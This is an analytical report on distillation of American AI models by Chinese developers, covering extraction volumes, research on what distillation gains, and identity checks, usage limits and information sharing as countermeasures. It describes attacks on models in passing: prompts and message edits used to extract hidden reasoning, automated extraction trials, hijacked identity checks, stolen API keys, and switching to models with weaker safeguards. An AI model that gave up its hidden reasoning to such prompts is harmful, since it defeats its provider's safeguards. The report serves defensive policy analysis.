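Doubts about the accusers' motives are more persuasive. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and argued in its February disclosure that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Outsiders can't check its figures because the account records and request logs are private. They also can't check whether Anthropic attributed a transfer station's traffic to the right customer, and attribution may be hard when one network serves several developers. However, Anthropic's account is somewhat more credible because it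 includes an embarrassing admission that its bans had not kept Alibaba out.

The evidence of distillation does not come only from the AI companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. CNAS cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice was widespread. Neither source shows that a particular company used fraudulent accounts.

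In July, independent researchers showed that they could recover hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models through a weakness that the companies have since addressed. According to The Stack, their work suggested that Moonshot might have found a similar method, and also implicated a Z.ai model. The findings make the companies' accounts of how developers extracted reasoning more believable, but can't confirm the number of exchanges.

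The joint advisory lists six companies, five of which are also among the seven in Anthropic's September report. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report. The agencies behind the advisory may have their own intelligence, but they may also have relied on information from the AI companies, so the advisory is not necessarily an independent finding.

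The advisory's claim about Fable and Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic describes only one distillation case involving Fable in September, in which Zhipu tried to target the model's cyber abilities but gave up because of the safeguards. Fable was available to the public for only about three days in June before it returned on 1 July, and Moonshot was already denying in July that K3 came from distillation. A company could collect millions of exchanges in three days at Alibaba's peak rate, so the claim is possible, but Anthropic's published evidence does not support it.

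The most recent allegation has the least public evidence behind it. According to IBTimes UK, The Information cited people with direct knowledge as saying that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. They reportedly turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. When IBTimes UK published its article, none of the three companies had confirmed this, and no one had released logs, account records or training data that outsiders could use to check it.

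## How much model output does a distiller need?

A few hundred answers from a stronger model can be enough to teach a student model one narrow skill. Developers who want a broadly capable model collect hundreds of thousands or millions. A KYC check is more likely to reduce a distiller's access than to end it. That is a serious problem for a developer who needs a million answers and can get only a tenth of them, but one who needs 500 may not notice the check.

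### What distillers use a teacher for

CNAS describes four uses of a teacher model, and they consume very different amounts of its output.

The most familiar form of distillation is fine-tuning on a set of worked answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, says such a set usually has around a million prompts, and that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part. The fine-tuning set for his institute's Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from February 2026, he considers ten times that amount very reasonable.

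Distillers use reasoning traces in the same way, except that the student imitates the teacher's working as well as its answer. The number of exchanges may not change, but each one is much longer. A 300-token solution might take 8,000 tokens of reasoning to find. Lambert thinks a reasoning model's answers would be very hard to train on without the traces, which is why distillers work so hard to extract them.

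In data cleaning, the teacher reads material that the distiller already has and marks the errors, duplicates and junk. If the distiller has a million solutions of 5,000 tokens each, the teacher must read 5 billion tokens but may write only "keep" or "discard" after each solution. A provider that looks for unusually long answers would miss this. Lambert says most distillation is fairly benign processing of this sort and that many companies' models can do it, so a distiller who lost access to one of them could probably switch to another.

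The teacher can also grade the student during reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Often a simple program can do the grading instead, such as when the problem is a sum. CNAS gives a harder example, converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every connected feature, which only a very capable model could judge.

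Grading can use up exchanges quickly. If the student makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, the teacher has to grade 160,000 attempts, and ten rounds would take 1.6 million exchanges. The DeepSeek exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure would have covered about one round even if all of them had been for grading, and only some were. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably experimenting, since it had spread its access too widely to supply a live training run. He also doubts that Chinese developers could afford to use the strongest models as graders, or would gain much from it, because model graders are unreliable.

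### Checking the token estimates

Anthropic counted exchanges, but developers usually measure training data in tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS repeats his estimate as the total for all three companies that Anthropic named in February. The third, DeepSeek, adds less than 4 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, so the total changes little.

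CNAS then compares this total with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune its reasoning model, R1. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, that this data came to 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that the extracted tokens, even divided among three companies, would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude".

"Orders of magnitude" implies at least a hundredfold difference. If the companies had split Lambert's total equally, each would have had 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's data. Their actual shares were far from equal, as the first three rows below show. The last two rows apply the same rate to the counts Anthropic published in September.

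| Company and disclosure | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Compared with 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 121 billion | 303 billion | 19 to 47 times |
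| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 236 to 590 times |

CNAS's claim therefore doesn't hold for any of the three companies it described, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's own dataset. The claim would hold for Alibaba, but Anthropic published Alibaba's count three months after CNAS's report. Lambert called DeepSeek's February use "negligible". It would be hard to say that of its July use, even though the July count includes requests relayed from its customers.

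The estimate for R1 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the data used to distil R1 into smaller models was only about 4 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. If both estimates describe the same examples, the higher one implies about 8,000 tokens per example. Using the lower one, the three companies' February total would be 41 to 103 times as large as R1's data, and would exceed 100 times only if every exchange were as long as Lambert's upper figure.

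The length of an exchange matters much more. The February total would equal the higher estimate for R1 only if exchanges averaged 400 tokens, the length assumed for the smaller fine-tuning job on rented chips. The real average was probably well above that, because MiniMax and Moonshot wanted examples of Claude writing code and using tools over many steps. But software for such work usually resends the conversation with each new request, so adding up whole exchanges could count the same text many times, and much of it would come from the distiller rather than Claude.

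Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK. The two ends of that range could have quite different results for a campaign the size of MiniMax's. A 90 percent cut would have left MiniMax with 13 to 33 billion tokens, still more than R1's fine-tuning data, while a 99 percent cut would have left it with 1.3 to 3.3 billion. Alibaba would have kept at least 15 billion tokens even after a 99 percent cut.

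### How much a student gains

A clean test of distillation's value would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS points out that outside analysts have neither the Chinese developers' starting models nor their data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. So the available evidence comes from smaller experiments, mostly with open-weight teacher models.

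Epoch AI examined several students that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's output. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, came fairly close to R1. It scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, where R1 scored 79.8 percent. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would earn about 25 percent, it scored 62.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5 percent. A student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent on AIME and 33.8 percent on GPQA. A student's size therefore limits what it can learn, as does the amount of teacher output.

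Epoch AI estimates that distillation let these students reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training computation than they would have needed without it. On MATH, an easier mathematics test, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between two tests and looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of how the Allen Institute built Olmo 3, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the effect of distillation.

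Epoch AI concludes, on what it calls weak evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a broadly capable model by several times. It doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold, roughly the gap in computing power between the leading American companies and many of their Chinese competitors. Distilled models may also do worse on other work than on the tests their developers had in mind, particularly when the work requires recalling facts.

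*NaturalThoughts* (2025), a controlled study, trained student models on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 reasoning examples and found that larger sets produced better results. The choice of examples also mattered. A 70-billion-parameter student trained on 100,000 examples outperformed DeepSeek's own distilled version of the same model on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, although DeepSeek had used the same teacher and more data.

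Earlier experiments had suggested that far fewer examples would be enough. Researchers who used two small, hand-picked sets, LIMO and s1K, found that adding examples improved the student little and sometimes made it worse. A narrow task may need even fewer. In *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026), a student learning to spot fraud improved little after about 100 of the teacher's reasoning examples. However, larger sets still helped when the researchers trained the student further alongside a second model that analysed the links between accounts or texts.

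A cap on each account would not hinder a distiller with such a narrow aim, and the teacher may not need to be a frontier model either. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that stronger teachers did not reliably produce better students. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B, a much smaller model. Students seem to learn best from reasoning that is not too different from their own. Lambert reports that in open research projects, too, the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model. If that model is open-weight, the distiller can run it without an account, so customer checks would not apply.

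### OpenAI's two students

OpenAI has tested how much a student gains from the reasoning that providers hide. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which the company published on 20 November 2026, describes training students from the same pretrained model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, while the other learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a customer normally sees.

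After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student with the exact traces did better only with the most computation tested, and the other student did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes this more favourably, saying the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", meaning when the models could use more computation while answering. Neither article gives the students' scores.

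The student without the traces apparently learned through practice much of what the traces would have taught it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two months earlier in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They criticise tests of anti-distillation measures that end right after distillation, because a real distiller would keep training. In their experiments, students that learned from data easily available through current APIs improved as much as students that learned from the full hidden traces. This counts against Lambert's view that answers are very hard to train on without the traces.

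OpenAI argues that its results still support protecting the traces, because this may limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. The argument is reasonable if the advantage at high budgets is real, since an attacker with a difficult target would probably let the model work for a long time. But both students in the experiment learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures only what hidden reasoning adds to distillation. Even if the traces were perfectly protected, distillers could still learn from the rest of the model's output.

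### Keeping the reasoning hidden

The independent researchers who recovered hidden reasoning in July cautioned that the similarities they found in Kimi K3 "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. OpenAI had seen attackers move encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and ask the model to write it out in readable form.

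With GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, OpenAI ties the model's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a user rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the newer models' reasoning. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse requests for its reasoning and uses classifiers to check its inputs and outputs, including data it passes to other tools.

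OpenAI tested these changes with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses, using six attacker models. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, their average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. When they tried to extract reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. OpenAI ran these tests internally, and human attackers with months to spare may find methods that the automated ones did not.

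The lower success rates would make large collections of traces much harder to build. If the rates applied to each attempt, a distiller who made a million attempts to extract earlier reasoning would get about 2,000 traces instead of 540,000. OpenAI could also investigate the roughly 998,000 failed attempts. But 2,000 good traces could still be enough to teach a model a narrow skill.

### Whether Chinese progress depends on distillation

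Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that Chinese developers would lose fairly little if they could no longer use American models. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils. He says distilled data mostly gives a student model a good start, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use.

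Developers can also train a model without distilled examples to start from. The model can attempt each problem many times, and developers can train it on the successful attempts. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, which worked but was less efficient. Beren adds that Chinese companies could pay experts at home to write out solutions, as American companies do, but distil because it is much cheaper. He thinks developers are more constrained by the need for good practice problems and reliable scoring, which distillation doesn't supply.

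Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. He also thinks Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out too soon to have been trained on Fable 5's output. His view of K3 contradicts the American agencies' claim that Moonshot used significant data from Fable. Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She said public information doesn't show how large a role it plays.

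CNAS replies that a good start also adds to the later gains, because a student that has learned from good answers can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning and so has more successes to learn from. Its developer can then use the improved student to produce better data for the next model. Distillation also shifts some of the work to American data centres, which helps companies short of chips. CNAS doubts that China's industry for expert-written training data is ready to replace American models, whereas Beren expects it could grow quickly if developers needed it.

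Chinese sources also suggest that developers value distillation highly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which reviews Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS also argues that firms in such a competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much on distillation if it weren't worth the money.

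That is good evidence that distillation is useful, but companies also pay for things that only save them money. Beren's case is stronger on whether Chinese developers could continue without American models, and CNAS's on how much harder that would be. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, a developer that lost access would need several times as much computing power to get the same result, or have to accept a weaker model. American export controls make the extra computing power hard to get.

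A limit on volume would probably give the least protection in fields where American models are far ahead, because a Chinese developer might need only a small set of their answers. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics, on which a developer could use a first set of answers from a frontier model to get its student model started and then rely on reinforcement learning.

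## Would identity checks stop distillation?

Identity checks alone probably wouldn't stop distillation. They would make banned accounts more expensive to replace, but a distiller who gets tens of thousands of answers from an account can afford to pay quite a lot for it. The checks would be much more effective if providers also limited how many answers each verified person or company could get. Even then, a distiller could buy other customers' conversations or move to a provider with weaker checks.

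### What a provider gains from knowing the customer

CNAS describes distillation networks in which a new account immediately replaces any that the provider disables. Replacing accounts is cheap while each one needs only an email address and a payment card. If an account also needs a passport and a matching face, the distiller has to find and pay someone to verify it. OpenAI's rule that each person can verify only one account or organisation makes this harder still, because the distiller can't use the same person twice.

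Identity records also help a provider connect accounts. OpenAI already closes whole networks of connected accounts, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report that describes the aim as leaving distillers with less data, higher costs and slower progress. Providers can connect accounts through shared network addresses and payment cards, but a distiller can change these much more easily than a face or a date of birth. If the same person is a director of four small companies that send similar coding questions, the provider can investigate the companies together and refuse her when she registers a fifth company.

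But the provider often bans someone other than the distiller. A person who was paid $50 to pass the identity check with her passport loses an account she never wanted, and the developer who paid her hires somebody else.

The records could also support prosecution. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials to access American services may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Payments connected with these offences could count as money laundering. Prosecutors still have to show who was responsible, and even a paid helper may be able to tell them where the money came from. Public attributions often lack such proof. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the July campaign without offering hard evidence. Prosecutors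 would probably have more success against resellers and helpers in countries that cooperate with the United States than against a developer's staff in China, but CNAS warns that resellers can close and reopen under a new company name.

### How distillers could get around the check

A distiller can use somebody else's identity. Anthropic describes how a Russian-speaking criminal group, which it calls GTG-50020, sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed everything between the victim and the real verification service. While the victim completed a real check with a genuine document, the group copied the document and the logged-in session, which it then used from its own computers. Anthropic does not name the services involved or suggest that its own checks were among them.

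Comparing the victim's face with the document would not reveal this, because both are genuine. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) argues that a company could still notice a verified identity appearing on a device that was not used for the check. Fingerprint sells software that recognises devices, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is reasonable. The method would be less effective against a willing helper, who can complete the check on whatever laptop the distiller provides.

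Thieves can also take over an account after its owner has passed the check. According to Anthropic, criminals search public code, mobile apps and websites for API keys that customers have left exposed, and brokers sell the keys to resellers, who use each one until it stops working. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that his requests blended in with the owners'. He was breaking into websites, but a distiller could use stolen keys too. The provider's identity records would then identify the victim of the theft instead of the distiller. Stricter checks might make stolen keys more valuable, because the keys would be one of the few ways to get access without showing an identity document.

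Resellers can pass identity checks. A reseller may be a properly registered company with a real director and a record of paying its bills on time, and its account looks much like that of an honest software company with many users. The shell company behind MiniMax's reselling service could probably provide all the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly ask businesses for. A check on beneficial owners would be more likely to reveal its link to MiniMax. CNAS suggests that providers look harder at any new intermediary that shares staff, payment channels or infrastructure with one that the government has already sanctioned. This would help with resellers that reopen under another name, but not with entirely new ones. For those, providers would have to make resellers check their own customers, and then audit the resellers.

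A company can avoid the check altogether by buying records of genuine customers' conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Limiting each customer's use would only slightly reduce the number of records available to buy. If ordinary users average 200 exchanges a month, a buyer would need three months of records from about 250,000 users to match the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A popular application or a large reseller could have that many users.

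Finally, a distiller can go to a provider with weaker checks. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of its Fable model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, they switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. These safeguards restricted the models' answers rather than who could open an account, but distillers would probably respond to identity checks in the same way. A provider that checks only the customers of its newest model may therefore just send distillers to its previous one.

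A model may have weaker protection when a company other than its developer hosts it. After the July campaign, OpenAI said its next step was to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products, according to Tom's Hardware. If OpenAI asked for a passport and one of its cloud partners asked only for a payment card, distillers would use the partner.

### What the check would add to the price of an answer

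How much an identity check hinders a distiller depends on what an identity costs and how many answers the distiller gets from it:

identity cost per exchange = price of one identity ÷ exchanges obtained before the distiller loses it.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that every account needs its own identity and that a distiller can buy identities that pass the check for $50 each, though the actual price could be much higher or lower. The first two rows use account and exchange numbers from Anthropic's disclosures, and the other rows change one assumption at a time.

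| Scenario | Identities | Cost at $50 each | Exchanges | Identity cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 24,000 | $1.2 million | 16 million | 7.5 cents |
| Alibaba, counting only the accounts in use at the peak | 3,500 | $175,000 | 151 million | 0.1 cents |
| Alibaba, if it used 10,000 accounts in all | 10,000 | $500,000 | 151 million | 0.3 cents |
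| Alibaba, with a limit of 1,000 exchanges a month per identity, over three months | 50,000 | $2.5 million | 151 million | 1.7 cents |
| The same limit, with all the exchanges in one month | 151,000 | $7.6 million | 151 million | 5 cents |

The second row is a minimum, because Alibaba used more accounts over the whole campaign than on its busiest day. But even with 10,000 accounts, the check would have added only a third of a cent to the cost of each exchange.

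Buying identities would add little to the cost of Alibaba's distillation. If an exchange contains 10,000 tokens and the provider charges an average of $5 per million tokens, each exchange costs 5 cents. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would then cost about $7.6 million, and 3,500 identities would add about 2 percent. The February campaigns would have cost $800,000 in usage and $1.2 million in identities, so the check would have more than doubled their cost. A distiller who pays with stolen cards avoids most of the usage bill, so identities could be the largest expense.

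With a limit of 1,000 exchanges a month, each identity yields at most 3,000 exchanges in three months. Alibaba would have needed about 50,000 identities instead of 3,500 and paid about 14 times as much for them. The limit would not have this effect without the identity check, because if unverified accounts cost a dollar each, 50,000 of them would cost only $50,000. With the check but no limit, Alibaba might have paid as little as $175,000. Most of the increase therefore comes from the limit, and the check makes the limit expensive to get around.

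A limit also prevents resellers from spreading the cost of an identity across many customers. Without one, a transfer station can verify an account once, sell access to a hundred people who want help with code, and let a distiller use the same account for very little extra. With a limit, the station can't sell anyone else the exchanges that the distiller uses.

A company of Alibaba's size could afford $2.5 million, but finding 50,000 people might be harder. They would need documents from countries where the provider offers its service, and each would have to show their face to a camera. The first few thousand might accept $50, but the price would probably rise as willing people became harder to find, and an operation that large would be hard to keep secret. Quick bans would add to the difficulty because the company would have to replace the banned accounts. At $50 each, replacing the nearly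 5,000 accounts in the first pool that Alibaba lost would have cost about $250,000.

The limit would do less to stop a distiller who needs fewer exchanges. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A developer who wanted a million exchanges over three months would need 334 identities, at a cost of about $17,000. Someone who needed only a few hundred examples to teach a model a narrow skill could get them all with one identity.

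### Honest customers who use a lot

Many people who chat with a model would never reach a limit of 1,000 exchanges a month, or about 33 a day, but a programmer who uses an AI agent would. An agent sends a new request for each step of its work, such as reading a file or running a test. If a typical task takes 50 steps, the programmer would reach the limit after 20 tasks, perhaps in the first week of the month.

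Businesses would reach the limit sooner. A shop whose customer-service assistant answers five questions a month from each of 10,000 customers needs 50,000 exchanges a month. It has only one legal identity, so it would use up its allowance on the first day. No provider could apply a flat limit to its business customers, and it would have to raise the limit for those that offered more proof.

This gives distillers a reason to pose as businesses. If a verified company could make a million exchanges a month, 51 front companies could match Alibaba's total in three months. If each company cost $10,000 to register, staff and supply with a plausible website, the total would be about $510,000, compared with $2.5 million for individuals, and the cost per exchange would fall back to about a third of a cent. With a limit of 100,000 exchanges a month, the distiller would need about 500 companies and $5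 million.

The check on businesses would therefore have to be much stricter than the check on individuals. A history of large purchases would not be enough, since distillers spend heavily too. Client references or contracts, like those Anthropic accepts for Red Team Access, would be harder to fake 51 times. The provider could also compare a company's use with its stated business. A shop's assistant should mostly receive questions about deliveries and refunds, so a million requests for worked solutions to programming problems would not fit that business. This comparison, which is the third part of a bank's check, would probably help more against distillation than another identity document. It also takes staff time, so it would be much easier to do for a few thousand heavy users than for everyone.

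### What the known campaigns suggest

Distillation continued after providers tightened their checks, but the checks may still have reduced it. Anthropic had strengthened verification for some kinds of account by February, and the much larger Alibaba campaign came afterwards. The distillers may have used other kinds of account, or demand for Claude's answers may have grown so much that the campaign would have been even larger without the new checks. Anthropic may also have become better at finding distillation. A fair test would compare how many answers distillers obtained through a route with a new check and through a similar route without one, but Anthropic's two disclosures don't break down the exchanges that way.

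It is also unclear whether the people behind the July campaign to copy OpenAI's models had to pass an identity check. OpenAI had required verification for some reasoning features since 2025, and they wanted the models' hidden reasoning, but OpenAI did not specify which models they targeted, according to Tom's Hardware. In response, OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and strengthened its sign-up controls, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. This suggests that OpenAI thought accounts had been too easy to open.

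The number of accounts that OpenAI acts against also suggests that accounts are cheap. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation this year, and that the pace increased significantly over the summer. Some of these actions may have been restrictions rather than bans. If OpenAI permanently banned 10,000 accounts a week, and each had needed its own $50 identity, distillers would have to spend $26 million and find 520,000 people to replace them for a year. That is unlikely, so most of the accounts were probably stolen or opened without a strict check. The summer increase could mean more distillation, better detection or both.

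The most encouraging evidence comes from Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which only organisations selected by Anthropic could use. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against either model, and that every campaign it found since February targeted its generally available models. But selecting organisations is much stricter than asking millions of people for a passport. Distillers also had less reason to target the Mythos models because they could still learn a great deal from Opus, and Anthropic might have missed an attempt.

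A distiller could try to get around identity checks by attacking an approved organisation instead of applying to become one. GTG-50020, the group that hijacked identity checks, wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, mainly to steal credentials, and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the group was after money rather than training data.

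### What banks and exchanges can teach

Banks have checked their customers for decades, but it is hard to measure how much crime this has prevented. Regulators can count the reports that banks file, but not the launderers who gave up or succeeded undetected. Reporting rose after the Bank of Boston was penalized, which shows that banks respond to enforcement, but not how many launderers this stopped.

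Online exchanges, where customers trade assets, are in some ways a closer comparison, because they often verify customers remotely with a photographed document and a selfie. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020 got past identity checks here too, mass-producing verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. Anthropic does not say whether the exchanges dealt in cryptocurrency. The group routed its traffic through home internet connections and used browsers set up to look like different people's. Bots filled in the sign-up forms, paid services solved the puzzles meant to stop bots, and other software read the confirmation emails and completed the identity steps. The group then stored the verified accounts for later use.

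The case shows that criminals can automate their way past remote checks, but Anthropic does not say how often they succeed. If software can produce verified accounts in bulk, an identity may cost much less than $50. At $5 each, the 50,000 identities in the cost model would cost $250,000.

Distillation is harder to stop than money laundering. A bank can freeze a launderer's money while it is in an account, but a distiller keeps every answer the model has already sent, even if the AI company later bans the account. Banks must also report suspicious customers to FinCEN, which can combine reports from many banks, while AI companies have no comparable duty to report distillers to a single agency. AI companies also mostly decide for themselves how strict their checks are, whereas a bank can be fined for neglecting its checks.

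AI developers have a commercial incentive to catch distillers, because serving one helps a competitor. Banks have less commercial incentive to catch money launderers, since they can profit from the deposits. Resellers and cloud platforms are closer to the banks' position.

Banks could also help stop distillation directly. CNAS wants FinCEN to warn financial institutions about transfer stations, which take payments from customers and have to pay for at least some of their accounts. A bank might recognise a reseller from hundreds of small payments to an AI company on cards with different names, even though the payers would look like ordinary customers to the AI company.

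### Identity and behavioural detection

Behavioural detection, which finds abuse from patterns of use, catches some distillers without any identity check. Anthropic found one reseller through an account that had a randomly generated email address and whose operator logged in through the same relays as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. More than a dozen unrelated customers used the account to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Distillers also reveal themselves when they test the defences. One developer sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign.

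Behaviour is less useful for detecting distillation once a transfer station has mixed a distiller's requests with ordinary ones. A distiller can also spread requests across many users. At the height of OpenAI's July campaign, each user sent only about four requests that matched the extraction pattern, too few for any volume limit to catch.

Identity checks work best against this tactic. If each of the roughly 4,000 users in that campaign had needed a $50 identity, the total would have been $200,000, or $12.50 per matching request. Moonshot's relay network, with 5,380 accounts and almost 300,000 requests, would have paid about 90 cents per request. Alibaba sent far more requests through each account and would have paid a fraction of a cent per request, but accounts that busy are easier to notice. A distiller who faces both identity checks and monitoring of account activity has to choose between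 paying for more identities and sending more requests through each account, which raises the risk of detection.

Checks can also reduce the damage from false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 10,000 of them belong to distillers. Its detection software flags 90 percent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

- 9,000 distillers' accounts;
- 99,900 honest accounts.

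Only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts belong to distillers, so banning every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. Suppose the provider instead asks the flagged customers, who are about 1 percent of all its customers, for identification. If 80 percent of the distillers and 5 percent of the honest customers in that group fail the check, the provider bans 7,200 distillers' accounts and about 5,000 honest ones. These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many distillers can pass. If only 20 percent of the distillers failed, the provider would ban more honest customers than distillers.

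Anthropic already uses this approach when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation, so that it can act against all of the organisation's accounts instead of banning them one at a time. An identity record could help with that if the documents are genuine, but borrowed documents could mislead investigators, who would then have to rely on the pattern of requests.

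### Changing what the distiller receives

A provider can also make its answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, and since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot edit the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. These measures don't depend on knowing the customer, so they work equally well against attackers who use borrowed identities. They also make bought records less useful, because honest customers never receive the hidden reasoning either.

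Limits on editing earlier messages can inconvenience honest developers, who may have ordinary reasons to do so, such as shortening a long conversation. A provider could lift these limits for customers whose identity and purpose it had checked. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it gave verified organisations summaries of its models' reasoning. The provider would then need to keep watching those customers closely, because their accounts would be the most valuable to steal or rent.

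American agencies suggest secretly sending suspected distillers to weaker models, but this doesn't combine well with an identity check. Asking a suspect for a passport alerts him, and he can move to another account before he has collected much poor data. But if the provider says nothing, an honest customer can't clear himself. A provider could reserve the hidden method for cases where it is already fairly certain, and ask for identification in doubtful ones.

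### Sharing warnings between companies

Sharing information is the main answer to distillers who move between providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have decided to work together against distillation, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and the government, and it passes technical warning signs to other model providers. It also worked with outside companies to shut down the distillers' accounts on their services.

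CNAS wants the industry to do this in real time and sees the Forum as a plausible place for it. Its proposal is modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material. A hash is a short code calculated from a file or text. The same text always produces the same code, but a company that receives the code can't easily work out the text. If OpenAI and Google both receive prompts with the same hash thousands of times, they can tell they may be facing the same campaign without showing each other what customers wrote.

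An ordinary hash can match only identical text, because changing a single word produces a completely different hash. Alibaba inserted a fixed prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, so companies could have hashed that prompt and recognised it elsewhere. A distiller who knew about the system could use software to reword the prompt every time. Companies would then have to compare meaning or patterns of use, which would reveal more about customers.

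The Forum doesn't include everyone it would need. When CNAS published its report in June, xAI was not a member, although the American government says distillers have also used xAI's Grok models. CNAS also wants American aggregators such as OpenRouter to take part, and they have a reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models.

The law is a further obstacle to sharing information about distillation. The 2014 antitrust statement covers the sharing of cyber-threat information, and a 2015 act exempted such sharing from antitrust liability. CNAS says distillation doesn't clearly fall under either, because distillers misuse a commercial service without using malware or breaking into a network. It is also unsettled how far the Stored Communications Act allows routine sharing.

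The clarification CNAS wants from the government would cover account details, patterns of use and hashed prompts, but not information that identifies legitimate users. A list of people who have failed checks or lent their names to distillers would be very useful to other providers, but harder to share lawfully than a list of network addresses. Some people on the list would be victims of identity theft, and any of them who are also customers would be legitimate users.

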